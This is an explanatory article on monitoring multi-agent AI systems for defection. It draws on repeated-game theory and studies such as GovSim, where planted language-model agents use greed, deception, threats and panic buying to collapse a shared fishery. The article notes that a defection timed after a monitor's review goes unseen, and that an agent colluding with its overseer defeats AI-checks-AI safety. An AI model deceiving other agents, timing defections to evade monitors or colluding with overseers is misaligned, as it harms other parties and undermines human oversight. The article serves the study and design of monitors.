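# Monitoring multi-agent systems for behaviour that undermines cooperation

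## How repeated interaction sustains cooperation, and why it can be fragile

A multi-agent system is a group of agents acting in a shared environment. An agent here is a program that chooses its own actions, today often using a language model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that groups of agents already trade million-dollar assets and recommend actions to military commanders. It predicts that such groups will also be used in energy management and transport networks.

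Agents in a multi-agent system usually have partly different goals. They can still all do well if each shows some restraint, for instance by leaving some of a shared resource for the others. In game theory, a cooperative equilibrium is a pattern of mutually beneficial behaviour that each agent has reason to keep to as long as the others do. An agent's agreed policy is the behaviour this pattern requires of it. Any departure from that policy is a deviation, and a deviation that benefits the agent at the others' expense is a defection. A monitor, which may be a person, a program or another agent, watches the system and raises an alarm when it finds evidence of deviation. The alarm is useful only if it comes early enough, and how early that is depends on what was sustaining the cooperation.

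### The prisoner's dilemma, played once and played repeatedly

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points (R, the reward). If both defect, each gets 1 (P, the punishment). If only one defects, it gets 5 (T, the temptation) and the other gets 0 (S, the sucker's payoff).

Defecting gives an agent a higher payoff whatever the other agent does (5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, 1 instead of 0 against a defector). Two self-interested agents therefore both defect and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither agent gains by changing its own choice alone. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda from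 the Center on Long-Term Risk, separates two quantities behind this result, greed (T − R, here 2) and fear (P − S, here 1). An agent may defect because it wants the 5 or because it expects to get 0 if it cooperates, and an observer who sees only the action cannot tell which.

When the same agents interact repeatedly, each can base its choice on what the other did before. A trigger strategy cooperates until it observes a defection and then punishes. The harshest version, grim trigger, defects in every round after the first defection. Tit-for-tat, which is milder, starts by cooperating and then copies the other agent's last move.

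Punishment deters only an agent that cares about later rounds. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent cares. A point in the next round is worth δ points now, a point two rounds away is worth δ², and so on. This factor can represent either the agent's patience or the probability that there will be another round. If it represents the probability of another round, the expected length of the relationship is 1/(1 − δ) rounds, which is 2 rounds for δ = 0.5 and 20 for δ = 0.95.

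Suppose the other agent plays grim trigger. Cooperating for ever brings 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which sums to 3/(1 − δ). Defecting now brings 5 at once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is the better choice when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. In letters, the condition is

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is what a defector gains in the round it defects. The denominator is its payoff in that round minus its payoff under punishment. A bigger temptation raises the threshold, and a harsher punishment lowers it.

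The threat also has to be credible. Clifton explains the usual test, subgame perfection, which requires that carrying out the threat be in the punisher's own interest when the time comes. Grim trigger passes this test in this game because, once both agents are defecting, an agent that returned to cooperating alone would get 0 instead of 1.

Repetition does not sustain cooperation if all agents know which round is the last. *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) credits this observation to John Nash, in correspondence that Merrill Flood quoted in 1952. In the last round, neither agent can be punished later for defecting, so both defect. In the second-to-last round, the threat of future defection cannot deter either agent, because both will defect in the last round anyway, so they defect in this round too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first.

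### The folk theorem

Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is one case of a general result called the folk theorem, so named because it circulated among game theorists before anyone published it. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) gives a version in which sufficiently patient players who repeat a game infinitely often can sustain any payoffs that are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if the players can reach them on average by some mixture of outcomes. They are individually rational if each player gets at least what it could secure with everyone else against it, which is 1 point per round in the game above.

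As Friedman and Oprea point out, the folk theorem supports permanent defection just as easily as cooperation, along with a wide variety of outcomes in between. Patience makes cooperation possible but does not select it over these other outcomes. A monitor therefore cannot infer the agreed policy from the payoffs, and has to learn from the agents' history or their designers which equilibrium they are supposed to be in.

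The theorem also assumes that the players have a good deal of information. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022), a paper on sharing scarce resources without money, states that players must be able to detect a deviation and identify who deviated. Identifying the deviator is trivial with two agents but may not be with five. If the agents can't tell which of the five defected, a grim trigger punishes the four cooperators along with the defector.

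### What slow detection costs

So far the other agent has seen the defection as soon as the round was over. Now let it go unnoticed for k rounds. The defector collects 5 in each of those rounds, and only afterwards drops to 1. Its total is

5(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) + δᵏ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation still brings 3/(1 − δ). Comparing the two and cancelling the common factor leaves 3 ≥ 5 − 4δᵏ, so δᵏ must be at least 0.5, and

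δ ≥ 0.5^(1/k).

With k = 1 this is the old condition. It tightens quickly as k grows.

| Rounds before anyone notices (k) | Discount factor needed | Expected length of the relationship at that value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 rounds |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.4 rounds |
| 5 | 0.87 | 7.7 rounds |
| 10 | 0.93 | 15 rounds |
| 40 | 0.98 | 58 rounds |

As a rule of thumb for these payoffs, cooperation can be sustained only if the agents expect to keep dealing with each other for about one and a half times as long as a defection can stay hidden.

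Infrequent monitoring can weaken the incentive to cooperate before any agent has defected. Suppose two agents have δ = 0.95 and a monitor reports after every round. Both do better by cooperating, because 0.95 is well above the threshold δ needed to sustain cooperation. If the monitor instead reviews the logs every 20 rounds, a defection timed to follow a review goes unseen for 20 rounds. The threshold rises to 0.97, so an agent that understands the schedule now gains by defecting, even though its character and payoffs haven't changed. The victim loses 3 points in every round that the defection stays hidden.

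The same condition limits how long detection can take before cooperation fails, since k can be at most ln 0.5 / ln δ. The limit is 13 rounds for δ = 0.95 and only 6 for δ = 0.9. Heavier punishment allows slower detection. If an outside authority could fine a defector enough to lower its later payoff from 1 to −5 per round, the limit for δ = 0.95 would rise from 13 rounds to 31. Capitaine and colleagues describe financial auditing in roughly these terms. An auditor usually cannot establish misreporting with certainty from a single period's accounts, so firms are kept honest by a late but severe penalty.

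The folk theorem still holds when observations are delayed, provided players are patient enough. *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) extends the theorem to players who see each other's actions after a fixed, finite delay. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) extends it to random delays, including a case in which some observations never arrive. The table shows how much patience can be required. For agents with a given δ below 1, delay can rule out cooperation altogether.

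All of this also assumes that an observed defection is identified with certainty. Noisy signals make cooperation more fragile, and are discussed together with the choice of what to observe.

### Dynamic environments and the shared fishery

The game above has the same two agents, payoffs and strategies in every round. An environment is dynamic when any of these can change: the payoffs shift, a common resource grows or shrinks, agents join or leave, or the agents revise how they play. The theory covers some of these changes. As the karma-economy paper notes, folk theorems exist for stochastic games, in which the game played in each round depends on what the players did earlier.

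Agents that learn are harder to handle because their strategies change over time. Hammond and colleagues propose treating a system of such agents as a non-linear dynamical system, with the strategies among its variables. Small outside changes, such as the arrival of new agents, can then cause an abrupt shift in the behaviour of the whole system, which they call a phase transition. As one example, they cite work by Leonardos and Piliouras on agents that learn by trial and error, where changing how much the agents explore can alter the number and stability of the equilibria in a game. Hammond and colleagues concede that most of this evidence comes from small abstract games with simple learning algorithms. It therefore shows that such shifts can happen, but is little guide to how often they will happen among language-model agents.

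A concrete environment helps here, and one test bed serves well because it is simple enough to calculate by hand. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim in which language-model agents share a resource that regrows. In its fishery scenario five agents fish the same lake, and the rules are these:

- The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish and starts full.
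- In each round (a month in the simulation) all agents decide privately and at the same time how much to catch.
- Everyone's catch then becomes public, and the agents can talk.
- The fish that remain double in number, up to the limit of 100.
- If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses and nobody can catch anything again.
- A run lasts 12 rounds at most.

The five agents can take 50 tons from a full lake, 10 each, and the remaining 50 will double back to 100. In general, they can take half the stock and it will grow back to its previous size. Piatti and colleagues call this amount the sustainability threshold. The threshold makes the fishery a social dilemma, like the prisoner's dilemma, because each agent gains by taking more now but all of them lose if everyone does.

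*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) revisits the original fishery experiments, and *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) builds on the same environment. The success rates that Piatti and colleagues measured are specific to models from 2024, but the arithmetic of the lake applies to any agents.

### Measuring fragility

A cooperative equilibrium is fragile when a small deviation, error or change in payoffs is enough to end it. Three quantities make fragility measurable rather than a matter of opinion.

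Fast detection protects cooperation against changes unrelated to detection, because it leaves a wider margin between the agents' actual discount factor and the minimum needed to sustain cooperation. With δ = 0.95, the margin is 0.45 if defection is detected after one round, but under 0.02 if detection takes ten. Suppose the payoff from mutual defection rises from 1 to 2, perhaps because the agents have found other partners to fall back on. With one-round detection, the minimum discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.67, still well below 0.95. With ten-round detection, it rises from 0.93 to 0.96, so the agents now gain more by defecting.

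Slack describes the agents' incentives but doesn't show how large a disturbance their cooperation can recover from. If two agents play grim trigger, a single mistaken defection ends their cooperation permanently, however much slack they had. If they play tit-for-tat, one mistaken defection leads them to take turns defecting, each in response to the other's previous defection. They then average 2.5 points each per round instead of 3 until another mistake breaks the cycle.

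The same thing can happen in the fishery. Suppose the agents understand their agreement as "10 tons each", and a mishap leaves the lake at 99 tons instead of 100. They take 50, and the remaining 49 double to 98. The next round leaves 96, then 92, 84, 68 and 36. The shortfall doubles every time, and in the seventh round there are not enough fish for everyone's quota, even though nobody has broken the rule. If each agent had instead agreed to take a tenth of the current stock, the lake would have stayed at 99 indefinitely, and taking slightly less would have refilled it. So the agreed policy has to depend on the state of the environment, and a monitor that checks catches against a fixed number would miss the decline.

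The remaining quantity, the collapse time, is the number of rounds from the start of a deviation until cooperation ends or the resource runs out. It depends on the system and on the size and kind of deviation. In the fishery it can be short. If one agent doubles its catch to 20 tons and the others keep taking 10 each, the lake is empty in the third round.

A system can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. Grim trigger with prompt detection has ample slack but cannot recover, while a forgiving strategy recovers well but deters defection less. An operator who measures only one of them can easily misjudge how much disruption the system can withstand.

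### The monitor's time budget

Collapse time sets the monitor's deadline. If detection time is the number of rounds from the start of a deviation to the alarm, and response time the number from the alarm until the response takes effect, then

detection time + response time < collapse time.

An alarm that misses this deadline comes too late to prevent the harm. Incentives set a separate limit, which was 13 rounds for agents with δ = 0.95 in the prisoner's dilemma. Detection has to meet whichever limit is shorter, so if a lake can empty in three rounds, monitors can't use most of those 13.

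Some deviations leave no time to respond. An agent that expects the other four to take 10 tons each can take the remaining 60 in a single round. Its catch is published only after the fish are gone, so a monitor that relies on published catches cannot help. The agent may still hold back if it values future catches enough, since 10 tons a round forever is worth more than 60 tons once if δ is above 5/6, or about 0.83. But a run has only 12 rounds, and an agent that knows which round is the last has no reason to leave any fish in it. The designer needs a hard limit on the catch to prevent sudden deviations, because the time budget applies only to damage that builds up over several rounds.

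A collapse that takes many rounds can also happen within minutes. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes in the flash crash. Hammond and colleagues note that later studies found that high-frequency trading algorithms did not cause the crash, though they contributed by exploiting temporary imbalances. At that speed, many rounds pass before a person can read an alert. A temporary halt to trading helped in 2010, and Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require similar pauses in other safety-critical systems. A pause lengthens the time a collapse takes, which is often easier than speeding up detection.

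### Whose cooperation the monitor protects

The same mathematics applies whether or not the cooperation is a good thing. For two petrol stations, cooperating means keeping the price high, defecting means undercutting, and the punishment is a price war. The condition on δ is the same, and so is the effect of delay. The high price is more stable the faster each station notices a price cut, so customers are better off when detection is slow.

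Hammond and colleagues define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Their main example is from Germany, where petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Assad and others found that adoption raised margins over the wholesale price by 28% in markets with two competitors, which Hammond and colleagues read as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to collude. This evidence comes from outcomes, and such a pattern can arise without anyone intending or agreeing to it, which is partly why it is hard to prosecute.

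In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) point out that a group's skill at cooperating can harm the people it excludes. Besides price-setting, they mention students who share answers in an examination and reviewers who ask authors for payment. They hypothesise that broad improvements in cooperative ability will be beneficial on the whole, but this gives no guidance on a particular group of agents.

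The problem also affects a monitor that is itself an agent. Several methods for keeping AI systems safe have one system check another, and Hammond and colleagues warn that these methods rely on the two not cooperating. A stable cooperative equilibrium between an agent and its overseer may be the failure that the operator fears.

Collusion and cooperation therefore differ in who is made worse off, which can't be determined from a record of the agents' actions. An alarm that goes off when one of two petrol stations cuts its price protects the stations, while one that goes off when both prices stay high protects drivers. Whoever sets up the monitor has to choose whom to protect before anyone can write down an agreed policy to test against.

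## Which behaviour erodes cooperation, and how quickly it does so

After choosing whose cooperation to protect and writing down the agreed policy, an operator should list the deviations the monitor should look for. Each entry should give the behaviour, what triggers it, the trace it leaves in the record, and how long it takes to make cooperation collapse. The trace determines what the monitor has to record.

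### Six kinds of uncooperative behaviour

Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, drew up a list of this kind from game theory and tested it in the GovSim fishery. Each of its six types of behaviour lets one agent gain at the expense of the group. The traces in the table follow from their definitions, their published sample plans, and the rule that everyone's catch becomes public after each round.

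| Behaviour | What the agent does | Trace in its catches | Trace in its messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy exploitation | Takes more than its share | High in every round, whatever the stock | Polite talk, or open self-interest |
| Strategic deception | Promises restraint while planning to defect | Higher than it promised | Promises that the next published catch contradicts |
| Threat | Demands a large share and warns the others not to object | High and steady, with a jump if anyone objects | Conditional warnings |
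| Punishment | Harms rule-breakers, even at a cost to itself | Modest until another agent exceeds some limit, then very high | States the limit beforehand and names the offender afterwards |
| First-mover advantage | Claims a large share early, so that the others have to adapt | Highest in the opening rounds | Early proposals that fix who gets what |
| Panic buying | Defects because it expects the others to defect | Rises as the stock falls | Talk of scarcity and of what the others will do |

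An operator can rarely identify an agent's type from a single catch. In the published plans, the greedy agent and the threatening agent both take 25 tons a month, and a panicking agent could easily take the same. To tell them apart, the operator needs to read their messages or compare several rounds of catches with the stock. Clifton distinguished greed from fear as reasons to defect, and the same distinction matters here because reassurance might stop a frightened agent but not a greedy one.

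The rules of the environment also limit the forms some of these behaviours can take. All agents in the fishery choose their catches at the same time, so a first mover can only take a lot early on or speak first in the negotiation. Because catches are public, a deceptive agent can lie about its intentions but not about its catches. If agents reported their own consumption, it could lie about both.

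Punishment is hard to place on this list because whether it counts as a deviation depends on whether the agreed policy includes it. In the sample plan, the agent takes 6 to 8 tons a round and announces that it will tolerate no catch above 8. When another agent takes 15, the first agent switches permanently to 40 tons a round, a strategy known as grim trigger. Cooperative groups in the experiment took 10 tons per agent, so a punisher with a limit of 8 would punish agents that believed they were keeping the agreement, unless its announcement persuaded them to take less.

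### What one uncooperative agent did to the fishery

Kulshreshtha and colleagues ran GovSim for up to 12 rounds with four agents, one of them uncooperative. That agent followed a plan from a separate system built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, rather than just an instruction to be greedy or deceptive. The system wrote five candidate plans, discarded any that broke the rules or did not fit the intended behaviour, and chose the one that scored best on fidelity, gain, persuasiveness and difficulty of detection. It revised the remaining steps after every round.

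They repeated this with six language models playing the agents. In each cell below, the first figure is for groups of cooperative agents and the second for groups with one uncooperative agent, averaged over the six behaviours. Overuse is the share of catches that exceeded the sustainability threshold.

| Model | Runs that lasted all 12 rounds | Average rounds survived | Overuse |
|---|---|---|---|
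| GPT-5-mini | 100% → 20% | 12.0 → 6.0 | 0% → 17% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% → 0% | 12.0 → 5.2 | 0% → 34% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% → 0% | 10.0 → 3.5 | 8% → 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% → 0% | 8.0 → 2.0 | 34% → 77% |
| Mistral-Large | 33% → 20% | 6.7 → 4.6 | 24% → 31% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% → 0% | 1.0 → 1.0 | 43% → 80% |

Among groups with no uncooperative agent, only those using the two GPT models kept the lake perfectly stable. The paper's abstract attributes that stability to cooperative agents in general, and contrasts it with uncooperative agents ruining the lake within one to seven rounds. Mistral-7B groups lost the lake after one round without an uncooperative agent, so adding one could not shorten their survival. Mistral-Large groups also failed without one in two of three runs. An operator can therefore blame a defector for a collapse only after running the same group without one and seeing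 it survive.

With GPT-4.1-mini, the fishery collapsed fastest under greedy exploitation and first-mover advantage, where Kulshreshtha and colleagues describe survival times as near zero. Threats and panic buying took longer to cause collapse. The fishery survived longest under strategic deception and punishment, though the paper is inconsistent about which of the two was slower. Punishment was slow because it starts only when another agent breaks the limit. Deception was probably slow because an agent that wants others to keep believing its promises can't take everything at once.

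The behaviours that erode cooperation fastest are also the easiest to notice. A greedy agent can be identified from its first published catch, but by then it may be too late to act. A deceptive agent leaves more time, but identifying it also takes longer, because a single broken promise could be a mistake and it takes several to show a pattern. How well detectors recognise these behaviours is a separate question.

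The uncooperative agent also did more damage when its plans were prepared more carefully. Kulshreshtha and colleagues combined survival, gain, equality and restraint into one score for the health of the system. The agent reduced this score to 51% of the cooperative baseline when it used a single plan without checking or revision, and to 16% when it used the full planning procedure. An operator who tests a monitor against a crude saboteur will therefore underestimate the damage a well-prepared one can do.

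These figures measure how much damage an agent can do when instructed to, not how often agents turn greedy on their own. The greedy agent even had instructions to be openly selfish and to deplete the area as fast as possible, although greed is defined as often hiding behind polite language. Three annotators found the intended behaviour in 29 of 30 runs, but there were only five runs per behaviour. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about whether the one miss was panic buying or deception.

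The environments are simple as well. Kulshreshtha and colleagues repeated the threat condition in GovSim's two other scenarios, a shared pasture and a polluted river, and health fell by about 85% in both, compared with 80% in the fishery. *Theory of Scene* (2026) explains that all three scenarios use the same arithmetic with different stories. The similar results therefore suggest that the story makes little difference, but they can't show that the result would hold for a resource that regrows differently. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that all agents in GovSim also have the same role and the same right to extract. In a deployed system, the agent with the widest access could do the most harm.

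### Collapse time from the size of the deviation

For a steady deviation, the collapse time can be calculated without running any agents. Take the five-agent lake, full at 100 tons, with an agreed catch of 10 tons each. One agent takes d tons more than that in every round and nobody reacts. The group then removes 50 + d tons and the rest doubles. If the stock was already short of 100 tons by some amount, the shortfall doubles and grows by another 2d. Starting from zero it becomes 2d, then 6d, then 14d, so the stock after n rounds is

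100 − 2d(2ⁿ − 1).

With d = 10, one agent doubles its catch and the lake fails in the third round, as before. With d = 2 the stock goes through 96, 88, 72 and 40, and the demand of 52 tons exceeds it in the fifth round. A deviation five times smaller buys only two more rounds. In general the lake fails in the first round N for which

2ᴺ ≥ 1 + 50/d,

so halving the deviation postpones the collapse by about one round.

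| Extra catch per round (d) | First round that opens with less than 90 tons | Round in which the lake cannot meet demand |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tons | 2 | 2 |
| 10 tons | 2 | 3 |
| 5 tons | 3 | 4 |
| 2 tons | 3 | 5 |
| 1 ton | 4 | 6 |
| 0.5 tons | 5 | 7 |
| 0.1 tons | 7 | 9 |

The middle column represents a monitor that tracks only the stock and raises an alarm when it drops below 90. A smaller deviation takes longer to empty the lake, but nearly all of the extra time passes before the alarm. In every row, the alarm comes at most two rounds before the failure. A monitor that tracks each agent's catch can detect 12 tons instead of 10 after the first round, which leaves until the fifth round to act, provided that a 2-ton difference is a reliable signal.

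The formula assumes that the group was taking exactly as much as the lake could replace. The groups in the experiment took less, since four agents at 10 tons each take 40 of the 50 tons that would grow back. One agent could have doubled its catch to 20 tons without harming the lake. A greedy agent that takes 25 tons, as in the published plan, pushes the total 5 tons over the threshold, and the lake should then fail in the fourth round. Survival times near zero are much shorter than that, so either the greedy agents took more than 25 tons or the other three raised their own catches in response.

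Reactions of this kind can do more damage than the original deviation. Unlike punishment in the prisoner's dilemma, punishing by overfishing destroys the lake the punisher was protecting. If the punisher in the sample plan starts taking 40 tons from a full lake while three others continue at 10, the lake fails in the second round of punishment.

The deviating agent also ends up worse off. At d = 2 it gains 8 tons over the first four rounds and a share of the last 40 tons in the fifth, after which nobody catches anything. It could have collected 120 tons over the 12 rounds by keeping to 10 tons a round. An agent that worked this out would not deviate in this way unless it cared very little about later rounds. Many overfishing agents may not have worked it out. Piatti and colleagues offered that explanation in 2024, attributing failures in GovSim partly to models' inability to simulate the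 long-term effects of greedy actions on the whole group.

### Erosion without a planted defector

More recent models can still deplete the lake without being instructed to defect. The ungoverned runs in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* used eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. Five agents each needed 7 tons a round to remain active, 35 tons in all, and a full lake could supply 50. Although the agents could talk to each other, only 72.5% of the 40 runs reached round 12 with at least one agent still active, and only 52.5% did so without any agent starving. Ordinary overconsumption therefore belongs on the list with the six strategic behaviours.

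Cooperation can also fail without a planted saboteur when a single mistake sets off retaliation. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a program that defected in the first round and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated again. Changing the order or names of the options, or paying in dollars instead of points, made no difference. When told in the instructions that the other player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 resumed cooperating in the third round.

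The result counts less against GPT-4 because the model knew how many rounds there would be, and because constant defection earns the most points against a partner that always cooperates after the first round. Other early models behaved differently. In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more in the repeated game than people usually do. In *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023), a GPT player told to be fair almost always cooperated with a partner given the same instructions. When the partner was told to be selfish, the cooperation rate fell below 20%, and the pair seldom cooperated again after a round of mutual defection.

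Those experiments used older models, but newer models also adjust strongly to their partners. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2. Some partners played generously, while others played an extortionate strategy, which cooperates just enough to keep the other player interested while taking most of the gains. The models' cooperation averaged 91% with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. A partner's reputation had a smaller effect. Adjusting to partners in this way protects an agent from exploitation, but it also means that one persistent exploiter can turn several cooperative agents into defectors. A monitor that joins late will then find widespread defection and have no obvious way to tell which agent caused it.

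Agents can free-ride without being provoked. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play a 15-round public-goods game. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to a common pool, which grew by a factor of 1.6 before the members shared it equally. With all seven in one pool, an agent got back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed, so keeping everything was the selfish choice. The instructions gave the agents no goal.

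Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues define free-riding as contributing 5 tokens or fewer. Non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B never did this. Among models trained to reason at length before answering, o1-mini free-rode in 69% of cases and o1-preview in 51%, though the o1-preview figure comes from a single run. But one setting of o3-mini, also a reasoning model, never free-rode.

For monitoring, how contributions change over time matters more than their average. Most non-reasoning groups became more cooperative as the game went on. Contributions in the o1-mini groups fell gradually to zero, o3-mini at two settings contributed roughly the same amount whatever happened, and o1-preview swung back and forth. In a gradual decline there may be no single defection to find, only a falling group average. The agents also chose in each round whether to join a pool whose members could reward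 and punish one another. The o1-mini agents chose it 28% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-4o agents. Moving to where nobody can impose penalties is visible, so a monitor could record it separately from contributions.

Later work complicates the idea that reasoning erodes cooperation. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models in four social dilemmas, including a three-player public-goods game. All six consistently defected in single-round games, whether or not they reasoned first. Their instructions gave them selfish goals, so their defection was less spontaneous than the free-riding in the earlier study. Repeating the game increased cooperation when partners stayed the same, but much less when partners changed, as the theory of repeated games would predict.

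*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) offers the widest comparison, with 25 models playing 38 games. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of cases in each of the first nine rounds but never in the tenth, the known final round. The two most recent Claude Opus models in the sample still cooperated about 57% of the time in that round. For an agent like Gemini 3 Pro, past cooperation is no evidence of how it will act in the final round, so monitoring has to track the approach of a known ending instead.

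Replacing the model inside an agent can change its behaviour as much as any strategy on the list. Affonso measured 50.3% cooperation for GPT-4o Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, so an operator who made that upgrade would have a much less cooperative agent under the same name. Yet in the fishery of Kulshreshtha and colleagues, cooperative groups of GPT-5-mini agents kept the lake full for all 12 rounds. The comparison is loose because the paper's appendix calls the model GPT-5.1-mini, and because agents in the fishery can negotiate, while Affonso's players saw only the rules and the history of moves. Still, a gap this wide suggests that an operator should measure an agent's normal behaviour in the environment where it will work, and again after every change of model.

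## Choosing what to observe and who observes it

To learn how an agent normally behaves, an operator can record four kinds of data: each agent's actions, the outcome for the group, the messages between agents, and the agents' internal states, such as their current plans.

| Record | What it reveals | What it leaves out | Main cost | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual actions (each catch) | Who departed from the agreed policy, and by how much | The reason | A meter or log for every agent | Each agent and the people it acts for |
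| Aggregate outcomes (the stock of fish) | Whether the group takes too much | Who took it, and deviations that cancel out | Often a single sensor | No agent individually |
| Messages | Promises, threats and proposals | Whether the agent will do what it promised | Storing and reading every conversation | The agents and anyone they discuss |
| Internal states | What an agent is trying to do, sometimes before it acts | Anything the agent hides or the monitor infers wrongly | Access to the agent's workings, or guesswork from outside | The agent's owner, including private strategy and data |

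GovSim publishes every catch, so a monitor there can see individual actions without collecting extra data. Elsewhere, an operator may have to rely on the other records.

Messages are fairly easy to collect if they all pass through one platform. *RV4JaCa* (Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor for a group of agents that helps hospital staff allocate beds. One component copies every message to a checker, which compares the sequence with a written protocol. If the checker finds a violation, a monitor agent warns the agents involved. The protocol can include rules about who may receive personal information, but the checker has to read that information too. The checker also can't detect when an agent sends the right messages and then does something else.

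Internal states are harder to observe. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (Kaminka and Tambe, 2000) studies simulated helicopter pilots, each of which follows a plan from a known list. A monitor can ask a pilot for its current plan, but only if the radio works. It can also infer the plan from the helicopter's speed and altitude, but several plans may fit the same behaviour. Language-model agents usually have no such list, and monitoring their internal signals requires different methods.

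Forcing agents to disclose more does not always help cooperation. In a shared-resource experiment with people, Dubois, Farolfi and colleagues found that voluntary information sharing could lead to lower average extraction than mandatory sharing (*Contrasting effects of information sharing on common-pool resource extraction behavior*, 2020).

### Why the stock does not identify the defector

Suppose a monitor can see only how many tons of fish are left in a lake. Five agents have agreed to take 10 tons each from the full lake, which should leave 50 tons, but only 40 remain. Agent A or agent B may have taken 20 tons, or all five may have taken 12. If A instead takes 14 tons and B takes 6, the expected 50 tons remain and the monitor sees nothing unusual.

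Watching more rounds does not help the monitor here, because A's extra 10 tons and B's extra 10 tons have exactly the same effect on the stock. Economists call this a failure of identifiability. More data would help if the sensor were merely inaccurate, because random errors average out.

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, worked out what signals must distinguish for the folk theorem to hold when players see only noisy public evidence. *Folk theorems by FLM (1994)* (2005), a blog summary, introduces their two conditions. Each action an agent might take gives every possible signal some probability. Individual full rank requires that no mixture of an agent's other actions produce the same probabilities as the agreed action, so any deviation changes the probabilities. Pairwise full rank also requires that deviations by two different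 agents change them in different ways. Formally, if agent A has m actions and agent B has n, the m + n lists of probabilities must have rank m + n − 1, the highest possible because both agents' sets include the list for the agreed pair of actions.

A small example shows why the pairwise condition matters. Two agents fish at opposite ends of a lake, and each can gain 10 tons by overfishing. The lake has a gauge at each end, and one of three readings appears with these probabilities:

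| | Normal | North low | South low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the agreement | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Northern agent overfishes | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Southern agent overfishes | 50% | 5% | 45% |

Suppose the northern agent gives the southern one 25 tons of fish whenever the north is low, and the southern agent does the same whenever the south is low. If both keep the agreement, each gives and receives an average of 1.25 tons a round. If the northern agent overfishes, it gives an average of 11.25 tons and still receives only 1.25, which cancels its gain of 10. The threat of this loss deters overfishing without wasting any fish.

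Suppose there is one gauge instead of two, and it reads "low" 10% of the time if both agents comply and 50% of the time if either overfishes. Transferring fish from north to south after a low reading would give the southern agent a reason to overfish. Deterring both agents requires that each lose 25 tons after a low reading, with nobody receiving the fish. Each then loses an average of 2.5 tons a round even when both comply.

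A separate, independent signal for every agent is the simplest way to meet the pairwise condition. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, call this a product structure. An operator also needs to know the table of probabilities, at least roughly, but often won't. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2010), in *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown*, give stronger identifiability conditions under which a folk theorem holds even when players are unsure how signals relate to actions.

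### Punishing everyone after a bad outcome

A group can sustain cooperation without identifying who defected, but its members will sometimes suspend cooperation when no one did. The classic account is Green and Porter (1984), *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*. Firms in the model agree to restrict output but cannot see one another's output, only the market price, which falls when a firm overproduces and also when demand is weak. If the price drops below a set trigger, all the firms produce more for a fixed number of periods and then return to the agreement.

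In equilibrium no firm ever cheats, so all price wars start because demand was weak, and the firms know this. They still have to fight these wars, because otherwise cheating would be profitable.

The earlier prisoner's dilemma shows how much agents can lose when they have only a noisy signal of each other's behaviour. Suppose they can't see each other's moves, and can't infer them from their scores because the scores also depend on luck and the stated payoffs are only averages. They share one public signal, which is bad in 20% of rounds if both cooperate and in 60% if one defects. Let L be the future loss that each agent suffers after a bad signal. Defecting gains 2 points and raises the chance of that loss by 40 percentage points, so deterrence requires 0.4 × L ≥ 2, which means L must be at least 5. But the signal is also bad in 20% of rounds when both cooperate, so even with L = 5 each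 agent loses an average of 0.2 × 5 = 1 point a round and receives 2 points instead of 3.

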